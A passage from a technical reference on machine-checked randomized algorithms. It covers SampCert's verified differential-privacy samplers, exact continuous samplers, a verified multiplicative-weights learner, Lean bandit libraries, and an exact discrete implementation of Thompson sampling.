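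Rounding the noise to a multiple of 2⁻³² before adding it doesn't work, because two databases whose true answers differ by 2⁻³³ then have no possible outputs in common. Filling the gaps in the noise doesn't work either, because the addition also rounds and creates new gaps. Mironov instead rounds the sum to a multiple of the smallest power of two that is at least λ, and limits it to a fixed range. The set of possible outputs then no longer depends on the data, and Mironov proved that the result is private if the code's logarithm is correctly rounded.

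In *Are We There Yet?*, Jin, McMurtry and colleagues (2021) carried out a similar attack on Gaussian noise, including the noise used to train deep learning models privately.

### A language with four operations

SampCert avoids floating-point numbers altogether. Its noise consists of integers, and it calculates with exact fractions. The discrete Laplace distribution with scale t gives each integer z the probability

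(e^(1/t) − 1)/(e^(1/t) + 1) · e^(−|z|/t).

The main theorem about the Laplace sampler is that its output has exactly this distribution, given uniform random bytes. A second theorem derives ε-differential privacy from the formula, with no further reasoning about the code.

De Medeiros and colleagues wrote the samplers in SLANG, a small language inside Lean. It has four operations:

- return a value
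- run a program and pass its result to another program
- draw a random byte
- repeat a program while a condition holds.

In Lean, a SLANG program is a function that gives each possible output a non-negative number, called its mass. If program p passes its result to program f, the mass of output v is the sum, over all intermediate results s, of p(s) times the mass that f gives v when it starts from s. This calculation runs forwards through the program, whereas pre-expectations in pGCL are calculated backwards.

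The k-th cut of a loop is the loop stopped after k passes, with no probability mass assigned to unfinished runs. As k grows, the mass of each output can only rise, and SampCert defines the full loop's mass for that output as the limit.

The masses in a cut add up to less than 1, and the proofs use this. If a loop tosses a fair coin until the first tail and returns the number of tosses, the output 3 has mass 0 in the first two cuts and 1/8 in every later one. If the masses in each cut were rescaled to add up to 1, the mass of 3 would be 1/7 after three passes and 2/15 after four, and it would approach 1/8 without ever reaching it.

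So for each output, the proof for this loop only needs to show that the mass reaches the right value at some cut and that further passes don't change it. Both follow by ordinary induction. The last step shows that the masses of the whole loop add up to 1, here by summing 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which also proves that the loop terminates with probability 1.

### Rejection sampling as a verified loop

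The SLANG program probUntil repeats another program until its result passes a check. Let p(v) be the probability that one attempt returns v, and r the probability that an attempt fails. After k attempts, an acceptable v has mass

p(v) · (1 + r + r² + … + r^(k−1)),

which approaches p(v)/(1 − r). The mass keeps growing here, so the proof tracks this formula from cut to cut instead of a constant. To choose one of 200 values, the sampler draws a byte and rejects it if it is 200 or more. Then p(v) is 1/256 and r is 56/256, which gives 1/200 for each value.

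Once Lean had checked this fact about probUntil, the other samplers could use it without reasoning about passes. They follow algorithms by Canonne, Kamath and Steinke, which the US Census Bureau also uses. The basic ingredient is a coin that succeeds with probability e^(−q) for a fraction q. If q is at most 1, toss coins with success probabilities q, q/2, q/3 and so on until one fails. The first k tosses all succeed with probability q^k/k!, so the number of successes is even with probability

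1 − q + q²/2! − q³/3! + …,

which is the series for e^(−q).

For Laplace noise, a loop tosses a coin that succeeds with probability e^(−1/t) until the first failure, and the number of successes is the size of the noise. A fair coin sets the sign. The sampler rejects "minus zero" and starts again, because zero would otherwise come up twice as often as it should.

The discrete Gaussian distribution gives an integer y a probability proportional to e^(−y²/2σ²). Its sampler first draws y from the discrete Laplace distribution with a scale t just above σ, then accepts it with probability

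e^(−(|y| − σ²/t)²/2σ²).

Multiplying out the square gives e^(−y²/2σ²) · e^(|y|/t) · e^(−σ²/2t²). The middle factor cancels the e^(−|y|/t) of the Laplace distribution, and the last factor is the same for every y. This leaves the Gaussian shape, and the result for probUntil accounts for the scaling.

Gaussian noise does not satisfy ε-differential privacy for any ε, because shifting it by 1 changes probabilities by a factor that grows without limit in the tails. SampCert proves a weaker property, zero-concentrated differential privacy, which limits an average of the privacy loss over outputs. For a count with σ = 10, this limits the change in any event's probability to a factor of about 1.7, plus an additive slack of one in a million. The proof uses Fourier analysis from Lean's existing mathematics library.

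De Medeiros and colleagues also wrote privacy proofs that each work for several definitions of differential privacy. Their proof for private histograms takes fewer than 50 lines and applies to any definition with a few basic properties, such as privacy losses adding up across successive queries. SampCert has more than 12,000 lines of proof in total, including about 3,000 for zero-concentrated differential privacy.

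### What the proof made possible

The first Laplace algorithm is slow when the scale t is large. With t = 1,000, it tosses its coin about 1,000 times on average. A second algorithm splits a number into a quotient and a remainder and samples them separately. Each part takes about 1.6 attempts, whatever t is. For small t, the first algorithm is faster.

A Lean proof shows that both sampling algorithms have exactly the same distribution, so SampCert picks the faster one at run time. De Medeiros and colleagues added this switch late in the project, and the privacy proofs needed only superficial changes. Without a proof, each new branch in a sampler could have introduced a privacy flaw.

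In a comparison of Python versions, SampCert's Gaussian sampler was more than twice as fast as the unverified implementation by Canonne and colleagues. IBM's Diffprivlib library was faster for small standard deviations, but its running time grows in proportion to the standard deviation, while SampCert's stays about constant. Diffprivlib also computes some of its parameters in floating-point arithmetic.

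Amazon Web Services has deployed only SampCert's samplers. The verified queries can also run, but the company's existing queries are part of a highly optimized database and would be hard to replace. A sampler has a simple interface, so engineers can swap it in without changing much else.

### From Lean to running code

SLANG programs can be run in two ways. Lean can compile them to C++ using 57 handwritten lines, which implement the four operations and start the program. For the deployed version, a translator turns SLANG into Dafny, another verification language, whose compiler produces Python. Both paths, including their compilers, are part of the trusted base. De Medeiros and colleagues ran a statistical test on the output of both.

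The 57 lines still contain assumptions. The C++ function that draws a byte reads it from the operating system's random source without checking that the read succeeded. If the read failed, the sampler would use whatever value was in memory. A one-byte read from this source practically never fails, but no theorem proves this. The source is also a pseudorandom generator, so, as with Zar, the strict guarantee holds only for ideal random bytes.

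The theorems don't cover running time either. In the first Laplace algorithm, the number of passes equals the size of the noise plus one. An observer with a precise clock could therefore estimate the noise and subtract it. Timing is the other weakness that Jin and colleagues study. De Medeiros and colleagues leave a proof that rules out such leaks to future work.

Exact noise also cannot compensate for a query that is more sensitive than its designer thinks. Mironov gives an example of a floating-point sum of about a billion numbers in which raising one number by 1 raises the computed total by 129. SampCert's queries return integers, which rules out this particular fault.

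### One proof for a family of samplers

De Medeiros and colleagues chose their method partly to avoid loop invariants about whole distributions, which they found counterintuitive to derive. Zilken and colleagues took the opposite approach in September 2025, and for some samplers the invariant is very simple. This is the Fast Dice Roller, which chooses uniformly among n values:

```
v := 1; c := 0;
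while v < n do
    v := 2v;
    c := 2c + fair bit;
    if c ≥ n then v := v − n; c := c − n fi
od
```

While the loop is running, c is equally likely to be any number from 0 to v − 1. Doubling c and adding a bit makes it uniform from 0 to 2v − 1. If 2v is at least n, the program returns any result below n, and these results are equally likely. It subtracts n from the others, which makes them uniform on a smaller range, so c is still uniform for the next pass. With n = 6, a leftover 6 or 7 becomes a 0 or 1 and saves one bit on the next attempt. The program uses 3.67 bits on average, compared with 4 for a loop that draws three new bits every time.

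This one argument covers every n, whereas a model checker, which explores a program's states automatically, can check only finitely many values. Because a sampler may reach its target only in the limit, a property that holds after every pass does not automatically hold for the final distribution. The proof rules of Zilken and colleagues justify that step. Termination needs a separate proof, which is easy here because the loop stops with probability greater than one half whenever 2v reaches n.

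### Specifications that other proofs can use

A verified sampler is most useful if a proof about a larger program can treat it as a built-in random draw. *Verifying Exact Samplers for Continuous Distributions with a Discrete Program Logic* (Marionneau et al., CPP 2026) presents a form of specification that allows this. The specification uses Eris's error credits, the budget of probability that a proof may ignore.

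Let d be the intended distribution and F any bounded non-negative function of the output. The specification lets a proof turn a credit equal to the average of F under d before the call into a credit of F(v) after the call returns v. In pGCL's terms, F is a post-expectation and the initial credit is its pre-expectation.

This specification fixes the distribution of a sampler that always terminates. Let F be 1 at a single value v and 0 elsewhere, so that the initial credit is d(v). A run that returns v ends with a credit of 1 and can therefore be ignored in the proof, so v has probability at most d(v). Swapping the 0 and the 1 in F shows that all other values together have probability at most 1 − d(v). If the sampler always terminates, these probabilities sum to 1, so v has probability exactly d(v). A proof about an agent can use the same specification with a different F, such as the chance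 that an action leads to a failure later.

### Drawing a real number digit by digit

SampCert, the Fast Dice Roller and Marionneau's specifications all concern discrete distributions. A real number has infinitely many digits, so no program can draw one completely. But it can draw digits on request and remember them:

```
new number:       bits := empty list
first N digits:   while bits has fewer than N entries do
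                      append a fair bit to bits
                  return the first N entries
```

Suppose a program requests the first three binary digits of a random number between 0 and 1 and gets 101. The number then lies between 0.625 and 0.75. If the program later requests five digits and gets 10110, the number lies between 0.6875 and 0.71875. The program behaves as if it had drawn an exact number at the start, without any rounding. To find the larger of two such numbers, it compares their digits until they differ, which takes two digits from each on average.

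Continuous-Eris, from May 2026, is a logic for proving such programs correct. The specification has the same form as for discrete samplers, except that the average is an integral. If a proof starts with a credit of ∫₀¹ F(x) dx and the program returns a uniform number x between 0 and 1, the proof then has a credit of F(x).

The difficulty is that the program returns before drawing any digits. Continuous-Eris borrows the presampling tapes of Clutch, which let a proof fix random bits in advance, but a tape holds only finitely many bits. The proof therefore considers runs of at most k steps, for an arbitrary k. Such a run can read at most k digits, so k bits on the tape are enough. These bits have 2^k equally likely values, and the average of F over them is close to the integral. A further rule supplies an arbitrarily small extra credit, which covers the difference.

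With these rules, the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq) has checked exact samplers for the uniform, exponential, Gaussian and Laplace distributions. The proofs assume two standard facts about integrals that are missing from the library they use. An exact Laplace sampler of this kind removes the cause of Mironov's attack. A program can add the noise to a count exactly and publish as many digits of the sum as it needs, because rounding an already private result reveals nothing more.

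### The cost of proof

Proofs of this kind used to take experts years. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that the original verification of the seL4 microkernel took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, and that verifying the C compiler CompCert took about three person-years.

Formal proofs about programs are quickly becoming easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project in which the language model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs run to 180 million lines, about 1.5 million per library. They show, for example, that a test program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size.

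Such properties concern single runs and involve no probabilities, so they are only indirect evidence about samplers. But the mathematics behind a sampler should not be an obstacle. Anthropic also had Claude formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, the system SampCert uses. The formalization took 11 days and produced 13 million lines with 29,500 intermediate theorems.

Verifying compiled code matters for samplers too, because SampCert's theorems cover only the SLANG program, and the translation to Python is trusted. If proofs about machine code become easy to produce, someone could extend the theorems to the code that runs, leaving mainly the hardware and the random source to trust.

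Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications and models. Samplers are a favorable case because a one-line formula can specify the whole distribution, but that formula can still be wrong. The article on SampCert describes the Laplace noise for a count as having variance 1/ε, when 1/ε is its scale. For ε = 0.1, noise with variance 10 would be private only with an ε of about 0.44. A sampler built to that description could match its specification, but the privacy theorem would fail. SampCert's Lean code, which includes that theorem, uses the correct scale.

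## Multiplicative weights: a randomized learner with machine-checked guarantees

Unlike a verified sampler, which draws from a distribution fixed in advance, a learner changes its distribution after every round, and its guarantee usually concerns its total loss over many rounds. Multiplicative weights is a well-known learner of this kind. Merten, Bagnall and Stewart (2018) presented its first verified implementation in *Verified Learning Without Regret*. They used Coq to prove a bound on the algorithm's losses and to prove that executable code follows the algorithm.

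### The algorithm and its bound

The agent repeatedly chooses from a finite set A of actions. Each action has a weight, which starts at 1, and the agent takes an action with probability equal to its share of the total weight. After each round the agent learns the cost c(a) of every action a, including those it did not take. Costs lie between −1 and 1. The agent then multiplies the weight of each action a by 1 − η·c(a), where the learning rate η is a constant of at most 1/2. A larger η moves probability faster towards actions whose costs have been low so far.

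*Certified Multiplicative Weights Update* (Stewart, Merten and Bagnall, 2017) gives a two-round example. The first action costs 0.1 and then 0.2, and the second costs 0.7 and then 0.3. An agent that takes the second action and then the first has a total cost of 0.9, whereas taking the first action twice would have cost 0.3. The agent's regret is the difference between its total cost and that of the best fixed action, here 0.6, or 0.3 per round.

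Under multiplicative weights with η = 1/2, the agent first chooses each action with equal probability, and its expected cost is 0.4. The weights then become 0.95 and 0.65, so in the second round the agent takes the first action with probability 0.59, and its expected cost is 0.24. Its expected regret is 0.17 per round.

The theorem is that for every sequence of T cost vectors, the expected regret per round is at most

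η + ln|A| / (ηT).

For the two-round example this gives 1.19, which is too large to be useful, but the bound becomes informative over many rounds. The best choice of η is √(ln|A|/T), which makes the bound 2√(ln|A|/T). With 1,000 actions and 20,000 rounds, the bound is 0.037. With a million actions it is only 0.053, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of actions. Halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

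### The proof through the total weight

Let Γₜ be the total weight before round t and ζₜ the agent's expected cost in that round. Since the agent's probabilities are shares of the total weight,

Γₜ₊₁ = Γₜ·(1 − ηζₜ).

A round that is expensive for the agent therefore shrinks the total weight. The total starts at |A|, and 1 − x is never more than e^(−x), so after T rounds the total is at most

|A|·e^(−η(ζ₁ + … + ζ_T)).

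Now take the best fixed action, and let OPT be its total cost. For x between −1/2 and 1/2, 1 − x is at least e^(−x − x²), so this action's final weight is at least e^(−η·OPT − η²T). All weights are positive, so no single weight can exceed the total. Taking logarithms gives

−η·OPT − η²T ≤ ln|A| − η(ζ₁ + … + ζ_T),

and dividing by ηT and rearranging gives the theorem. The limit of 1/2 on η keeps x in the range where the second inequality holds.

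### From the theorem to running code

Merten and colleagues connect the theorem to code through three layers. The top layer is a mathematical function from a list of cost vectors to a table of weights. The middle layer is a program in a small language that has commands for updating weights and exchanging messages, and formal rules for what each command does. The bottom layer is an interpreter that executes the commands and stores the weights in a balanced search tree.

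Each layer refines the one above it, so the upper layer can output every sequence of distributions that the lower one can. Merten and colleagues proved the regret bound only for the top layer, but it also holds for the interpreter because refinements compose. The development had 7,862 lines when Stewart and colleagues presented it.

These are ordinary refinement proofs and need neither couplings nor pre-expectations. The program makes no random choices, so it always outputs the same distributions for the same cost vectors. Probability appears in the proof only in the weighted average ζₜ.

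The interpreter calculates exactly, using fractions whose denominators are powers of two. Bagnall, Merten and Stewart (2017) explain in *Brief Announcement* that this determined the choice of update rule. A common variant multiplies each weight by e^(−η·c(a)), which such fractions cannot represent. The ideal η is also usually irrational, so Merten and colleagues proved a version of the bound for values near it. In the example with 1,000 actions and 20,000 rounds, using η = 1/64 instead of the ideal value raises the bound only from 0.0372 to 0.0377.

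Storing the weights exactly can take a lot of memory. If η is 1/64 and costs have ten binary digits, each round can add 16 binary digits to every weight, so after 20,000 rounds a single weight could have 320,000 binary digits.

### The missing draw

The verified client sends its whole distribution to the environment and never picks an action. An agent that has to take one action at a time also needs a sampler, which the proof doesn't include. Zar, which Bagnall later helped to build, can produce exact samplers from lists of integer weights. But with exact weights, the probabilities have such large denominators that Zar would probably run out of memory within a few rounds.

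Rounding the probabilities before the draw solves this and adds very little to the regret. If the rounded distribution has an additive error of δ, the expected cost of a round changes by at most 2δ, because costs span a range of 2. Suppose the agent has 1,000 actions, keeps 32 binary digits of each probability and gives the remainder to one action. The additive error is then below 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, which adds less than a millionth to the regret per round. Rounding the stored weights would also save memory but would require a further proof, because the errors carry over to later rounds.

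The trusted base includes the same Coq and OCaml tools as Zar's, and unverified OCaml code that sends and receives messages. When several clients work together, they communicate through an OCaml server, and the proof covers only a mathematical model of that server.

### Many learners in one network

Merten and colleagues built the learner mainly for distributed systems. In their routing example, several agents each choose a path through a network, and the delay on each link rises linearly with its traffic. Every agent runs multiplicative weights. A server collects their distributions over paths and sends each agent the expected delay of each path, given the other agents' distributions.

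If every agent's regret is at most ε per round, then no agent could have lowered its average cost by more than ε by always taking the same path while the others behaved as they did. Game theorists call this an ε-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. The group's total cost can still be high, but in "smooth" games there is a limit on it.

To define smoothness, take any two joint choices s and s*, and let each agent in turn switch from its part of s to its part of s* while the others stay put. The game is (λ, μ)-smooth if the costs that the switching agents pay always add up to at most λC(s*) + μC(s), where C is the total cost to all agents. In the equilibrium, each agent pays at most ε more than it would after such a switch. Adding this up over N agents, with s* as the best joint choice and C as the expected total cost in equilibrium, gives

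C ≤ λC(s*) + μC + Nε, and therefore C ≤ (λC(s*) + Nε)/(1 − μ).

For the routing game, λ is 5/3 and μ is 1/3, so the total cost is at most 2.5 times the best possible, plus 1.5Nε. With five agents and ε = 0.0375, the extra term is 0.28. Merten and colleagues proved this bound in Coq for a model of the whole system, including the server. The same factor of 2.5 applies to their second example, which distributes network traffic over several servers. The method gives no cost bound for games that are not smooth, such as those in which the agents build the network themselves.

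The guarantee applies to the average over all rounds, not to the last round alone. In an experiment with five agents and 50 rounds, Stewart and colleagues found that the cost fell by roughly half. The theorem doesn't explain this result, because the regret bound after 50 rounds is still about 0.24, even with two paths.

### What the opponent sees

An oblivious opponent fixes all its moves before the agent makes any random draw, while an adaptive opponent reacts to the agent's past draws. The regret theorem holds for every sequence of cost vectors, so Merten and colleagues can treat both kinds alike. They record the costs an adaptive opponent produced during a run and pass the list to the top-level function.

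If an agent actually draws its actions, the bound on expected regret still holds as long as the opponent must fix each round's costs before the draw, because the agent's expected cost in that round is still the weighted average. An opponent that sees the draw first, or can predict the agent's random generator, can assign a cost of 1 to the chosen action and 0 to all others. The agent then incurs a cost of 1 in every round, while at least one action costs at most 1/|A| per round on average. With two actions, any learner's regret is therefore at least 0.5 per round.

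Even where the bound holds, it can mean little against an adaptive opponent. Suppose an agent can share or grab, and the costs depend on what it did in the previous round:

| Previous action | Cost of sharing | Cost of grabbing |
|---|---|---|
| Share | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Grab | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Grabbing has a loss 0.1 lower than sharing in every round, so multiplicative weights moves towards it and ends up with a loss of about 0.9 per round. Its regret is close to zero because sharing would have had an even higher loss in those rounds. But an agent that had shared from the start would have had a loss of only 0.2 per round. Regret compares the agent with a fixed action on the losses that occurred, and only an oblivious opponent would have set the same losses if the agent had always played that action.

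*Counterfactual Regret for Reflective Agents with Lean-Verified Guarantees* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the stricter comparison, in which each alternative procedure is evaluated on the environment's responses to that procedure's own actions, to language-model agents that learn by storing notes between tasks. The paper's Lean proofs show that the average excess loss vanishes under certain conditions. One term of the bound adds a fixed amount for every new run of a chosen policy, so it vanishes only if the runs get longer as the number of tasks grows.

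### A logic for oblivious opponents

Demonic choice in pGCL is adaptive, which makes it too pessimistic for algorithms that rely on hidden randomness. *Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (Chen, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a cache that holds one of two pages. In each round, an opponent requests a page. If the page is missing, the program counts a miss and tosses a fair coin to decide which page to hold next. An adaptive opponent always requests the missing page, so every request is a miss. Against an oblivious opponent, the probability that all n requests miss is 2⁻ⁿ, or about one in a thousand for ten requests.

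Chen and colleagues' overview also gives the chance of a miss as exactly 1/2 in each round. This is correct for the first round and after a miss, but a hit leaves the cache unchanged. An oblivious opponent who knows the program's text can exploit this with a fixed list of requests that alternates between the two pages. The chance of a miss is then 1/2 in the first round, 3/4 in the second and 5/8 in the third, and it approaches 2/3.

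The logic represents the opponent as an infinite list of numbers, fixed before the program starts. Each open choice reads the next entry. The meaning of a program is a distribution over pairs of a final state and a position in the list. In the earlier example with one coin toss and one demonic choice, the two values now match with probability 1/2 whether the toss or the choice comes first.

Information can still leak through the position in the list:

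```
x := fair bit
if x = 0 then y := opponent's choice of 0 or 1
z := opponent's choice of 0 or 1
```

Suppose the list starts with 1, 0. If x is 1, the program skips y, and z gets the first entry, which is 1. If x is 0, y gets the first entry and z gets the second, which is 0. So z always equals x, even though the opponent never saw the coin.

The logic therefore labels each random variable as private or leaked. A variable is private if it is independent of the position in the list. When the opponent makes a choice, a proof may assume that the choice is independent of the private variables but not of the leaked ones. A learner that requests exactly one cost vector per round, whatever it drew, keeps its draws private. A learner that requests a second cost vector only after certain actions can leak them.

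Chen and colleagues prove that the oblivious model refines the adaptive one, so proof rules for adaptive opponents remain valid. They wrote the proofs on paper first, then formalized them in Lean with help from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

### Bandit algorithms in Lean

Multiplicative weights requires the cost of every action, but in a bandit problem the agent sees only the reward of the action it took. Merten and colleagues left this case to future work. Degenne and Rauber formalize it in *Bandit algorithms in Lean*. Their library has since become part of a broader project, Lean Machine Learning.

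Lean Machine Learning's tutorial *Defining an Algorithm* defines an algorithm as a distribution for the first action and a policy for all later ones. An environment has the same form, with feedback in place of actions. A random sequence of actions and a random sequence of feedback form an interaction between an algorithm and an environment if each new entry has the prescribed distribution given everything before it.

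The library includes a proof that such an interaction always exists and that any two interactions of the same algorithm and environment have the same joint distribution. A theorem about the distribution of rewards therefore applies to every implementation with the right conditional distributions, however it generates its randomness. For the same reason, a proof can use whichever model is most convenient. *LeanBandits* (Degenne, 2025) describes a second model in which each action has its own stream of rewards and the agent reveals the next one whenever it takes that action. This model is useful because averages of a fixed number of independent rewards are easier to bound than averages over a number of rewards that depends on the agent's choices.

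Degenne and Rauber prove regret bounds for two algorithms. Explore-then-commit tries each of K actions m times and then always takes the one with the best average. Let Δ be the gap between an action's mean reward and the best mean. If the noise in the rewards has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance 1, the expected regret after T rounds is at most the sum over all actions of

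mΔ + (T − Km)·Δ·e^(−mΔ²/4).

The first term is the loss from trying the action, and the second is the loss from committing to it by mistake. With two actions, a gap of 0.5, 10,000 rounds and m = 100, the bound is about 60, whereas choosing at random throughout would lose 2,500.

The second algorithm, UCB (upper confidence bound), scores each action by its average reward plus a bonus that shrinks as the agent tries the action more often, and takes the action with the highest score. Its regret bound grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. Separately, *Verification of Discrete Upper Confidence Bound algorithm in Isabelle/HOL* (Faber, 2026) verifies regret bounds for UCB in another proof assistant.

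In both algorithms, the history determines the next action, and only the rewards are random. The definitions also cover randomized policies such as Thompson sampling, but the library's spring 2026 summary lists no regret bound for Thompson sampling. Lean Machine Learning's *Roadmap* includes prediction with expert advice, the setting of multiplicative weights, in the project's first-year plan.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

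The library's theorems are about algorithms that calculate with exact real numbers. Degenne's chapter on practical algorithms proposes writing each algorithm once, for real numbers, and having Lean translate it into a floating-point version. The theorems would not apply directly to the floating-point version, but it would differ from the original only through the translation. In most published research, the theorem is about pseudocode and the experiments run on a separate program, usually in Python. The 2025 text still lists describing the translation as work to do. The roadmap also includes a small language for random programs, to connect executable algorithms with their specifications.

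Rounding errors of around 10⁻¹² in UCB's scores barely weaken its guarantee. As long as the averages stay within their confidence ranges, the proof shows that the chosen action's mean reward falls short of the best by at most twice that action's bonus. If rounding shifts every score by at most e, the chosen action's exact score can be up to 2e below the highest, so the shortfall is at most twice the bonus plus 2e.

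The additive error between the two versions can still reach its maximum of 1 for some histories. When two scores are almost equal, the exact algorithm may take one action with certainty while the floating-point version takes the other. A proof that required the two policies to have similar distributions would fail in this case, even though their regret is almost the same.

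## Thompson sampling on a bandit

Unlike UCB and explore-then-commit, Thompson sampling draws its next action at random, and its regret bounds depend on the probabilities of that draw. A proof about Thompson sampling code must therefore show that the code takes each action with the right probability after every history.

### The algorithm

The simplest setting has K actions, called arms. Each arm pays a reward of 1 with a fixed but unknown probability, and 0 otherwise. Thompson proposed the method in 1933 for allocating medical treatments, according to Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*. The agent starts with a uniform prior, which treats every success probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After S successes and F failures on an arm, Bayes' rule gives the posterior Beta(S + 1, F + 1), a distribution whose density at x is proportional to x^S·(1 − x)^F. In each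 round the agent

1. draws a number from each arm's posterior
2. takes the arm with the highest number
3. adds the resulting success or failure to that arm's counts.

Given the history, the drawn numbers have the same joint distribution as the unknown success probabilities. The arm with the highest number therefore has the same distribution as the best arm, so the agent takes each arm with the posterior probability that it is best. This property is called probability matching. Below, α(a, h) is the posterior probability that arm a is best after history h.

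Suppose one arm has two successes and one failure, and a second arm is untried. The first arm's posterior has density 12x²(1 − x), and a draw for the untried arm falls below x with probability x. The agent takes the first arm with probability

∫₀¹ 12x²(1 − x)·x dx = 12·(1/4 − 1/5) = 3/5.

Probability matching means taking each arm with the posterior probability that it is best, not in proportion to its payoff. If one arm has succeeded 600 times in 1,000 and another 500 times in 1,000, the second is best with a posterior probability of only about three in a million, and the agent takes it with that probability.

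### Regret bounds

Kaufmann and colleagues bound the expected regret for arms with fixed success probabilities. Let μ* be the highest success probability, μₐ that of arm a, and Δₐ the gap between them. Let

D(p, q) = p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which measures how easily data from an arm with success probability p rule out the value q. For every ε > 0, the regret after T rounds is at most

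(1 + ε)·Σ Δₐ·(ln T + ln ln T)/D(μₐ, μ*) + C,

where the sum runs over the inferior arms and C does not depend on T. Lai and Robbins had shown that no algorithm with low regret on every such bandit can have slower growth. With success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, each tenfold increase in the number of rounds eventually adds about 11 to the regret.

The constant C depends on the arms and can be large. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) gives a worst-case bound of order √(KT ln T), which doesn't depend on the gaps.

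Bayesian regret is the average of the regret over the prior. Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, prove that for rewards between 0 and 1 it is at most

2·min(K, T) + 4·√(KT(2 + 6 ln T)).

The bound holds for every prior, including those under which one arm's results give information about another's, but the agent must use the prior from which the arms are drawn. With two arms and a million rounds, the bound is about 52,000, or 0.05 per round. Choosing at random would give an expected regret of about 167,000 under the uniform prior. After 10,000 rounds, the bound is 4,285, but random choice has an expected regret of only 1,667, so the bound is informative only for long runs.

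### Where the proof uses the action probabilities

Let f(a) be the success probability of arm a, A the arm the agent takes and A* the best arm. Let U(a) be any upper estimate of f(a) calculated from the history. Once the history is fixed, U is a fixed function. By probability matching, A and A* have the same distribution given the history, so U(A) and U(A*) have the same average. This gives

E[f(A*) − f(A)] = E[f(A*) − U(A*)] + E[U(A) − f(A)].

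The first term on the right is positive only if the upper estimate for the best arm is too low, which is rare. The second is at most the width of the confidence interval for the arm just taken, except in similarly rare cases. That interval shrinks each time the agent takes the arm, so the sum of the widths grows slowly over many rounds. Thompson sampling never calculates U, so the proof can use whichever U gives the lowest bound. *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (2026) still analyzes both UCB and Thompson sampling with the same decomposition of this kind.

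So the code only has to take each arm a with probability α(a, h) after every history h. It doesn't have to draw from a Beta distribution. The proof by Kaufmann and colleagues analyzes the individual Beta draws, but their theorem applies to any code that meets this condition, because the arms and the action probabilities after each history determine the joint distribution of all actions and rewards, and hence the regret.

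Because the condition concerns probabilities given the history, each round needs fresh random bits, as repeated samples from Zar do.

Thompson sampling gives every available arm a positive probability, so the sampling rule cannot ban an action by itself. Russo and Van Roy allow the set of available arms to change from round to round, for example to include only cautious actions. The agent then chooses each available arm with the probability that it is the best of them, and regret is measured against the available arm that is actually best.

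### One round as a program

In the style of pGCL, one round looks like this:

```
for each arm a do
    θ[a] := draw from Beta(S[a] + 1, F[a] + 1)
od;
i := the arm with the largest θ;
(S[i] := S[i] + 1)  μ[i]⊕  (F[i] := F[i] + 1)
```

The last line is the environment's part, where μ[i] is the success probability of arm i, which the agent doesn't know. For the lines above it, if the post-expectation is 1 when i = a and 0 otherwise, the weakest pre-expectation should be α(a, h). Because the probabilities α(a, h) add up to 1 over the arms, it is enough to prove that each is a lower bound on the corresponding weakest pre-expectation.

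The difficulty is the draw from a Beta distribution. Even with loops, a pGCL program has only countably many possible results. A Beta draw can be any real number between 0 and 1, so its pre-expectation is an integral, which the rules of pGCL do not cover.

Real code draws a floating-point number instead. Its additive error against the Beta distribution is 1, the maximum, because the code always returns a floating-point number, while a Beta draw has probability 0 of being one. To be useful, the comparison must be with a Beta draw rounded to the nearest floating-point number. If each arm's routine has an additive error of at most δ against this rounded draw, the choice among K arms has an error of at most Kδ plus the probability of a tie. For two arms with 5,000 observations each and success rates near one half, a tie in double precision has a probability of a few in 10¹⁵, which is small enough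 to ignore.

δ is usually unknown. Standard libraries use algorithms designed for exact real arithmetic, and *Random Variate Generation with Formal Guarantees* (2025) observes that the distribution they produce is generally unknown and intractable to quantify. The paper starts instead from a finite-precision program for the cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability of a result at or below each value. An automatic method then generates draws that exactly follow the distribution this program defines. The remaining error is the difference between the program's function and the true Beta cumulative distribution function, which one can analyze without studying a sampler.

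Drawing digits on demand avoids rounding. *Verifying Exact Samplers for Continuous Distributions with a Discrete Program Logic* verifies a program that returns the larger of two uniform draws, which has density 2x. This is Beta(2, 1), the posterior of an arm with one success and no failures, so a machine-checked exact sampler already exists for that case.

### A shuffle in place of real numbers

Thompson sampling depends only on how the draws rank, so it has an exact discrete implementation. The derivation below is original to this reference, and no proof assistant has checked it.

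Kaufmann and colleagues' regret proof uses the fact that, for whole numbers a and b, the probability that a draw from Beta(a, b) is at most y equals the probability of at least a successes in a + b − 1 tosses of a coin with success probability y. Each toss can be simulated by a uniform draw between 0 and 1 that counts as a success if it is at most y. At least a of these draws are at most y exactly when the a-th smallest draw is at most y. So Beta(a, b) is the distribution of the a-th smallest of a + b − 1 uniform draws.

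For an arm with S successes and F failures, the agent can get the Beta draw by making S + F + 1 uniform draws and taking the (S + 1)-th smallest. The arm with the highest Beta draw depends only on the order of the uniform draws across all arms, and every order is equally likely. The agent can therefore shuffle a single deck containing S + F + 1 cards for each arm, find each arm's (S + 1)-th card, and choose the arm whose card comes last.

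In the earlier example, the arm with two successes and one failure has four cards, of which the third counts, and the untried arm has one card. The first arm wins if the untried arm's card is in one of the first three of the five positions. This happens with probability 3/5, matching the integral.

The agent doesn't need to shuffle the whole deck. Counted from the end, an arm's (S + 1)-th card is its (F + 1)-th, so the agent can deal from the end and stop as soon as some arm has received one card more than it has failures:

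```
for each arm a do
    cards[a] := S[a] + F[a] + 1;  need[a] := F[a] + 1
od;
repeat
    draw one of the remaining cards uniformly; i := its arm
    cards[i] := cards[i] − 1;  need[i] := need[i] − 1
until need[i] = 0
take arm i
```

In the example, the first arm needs two cards and the untried arm needs one. The first arm wins if it receives the first two cards, which happens with probability 4/5·3/4 = 3/5.

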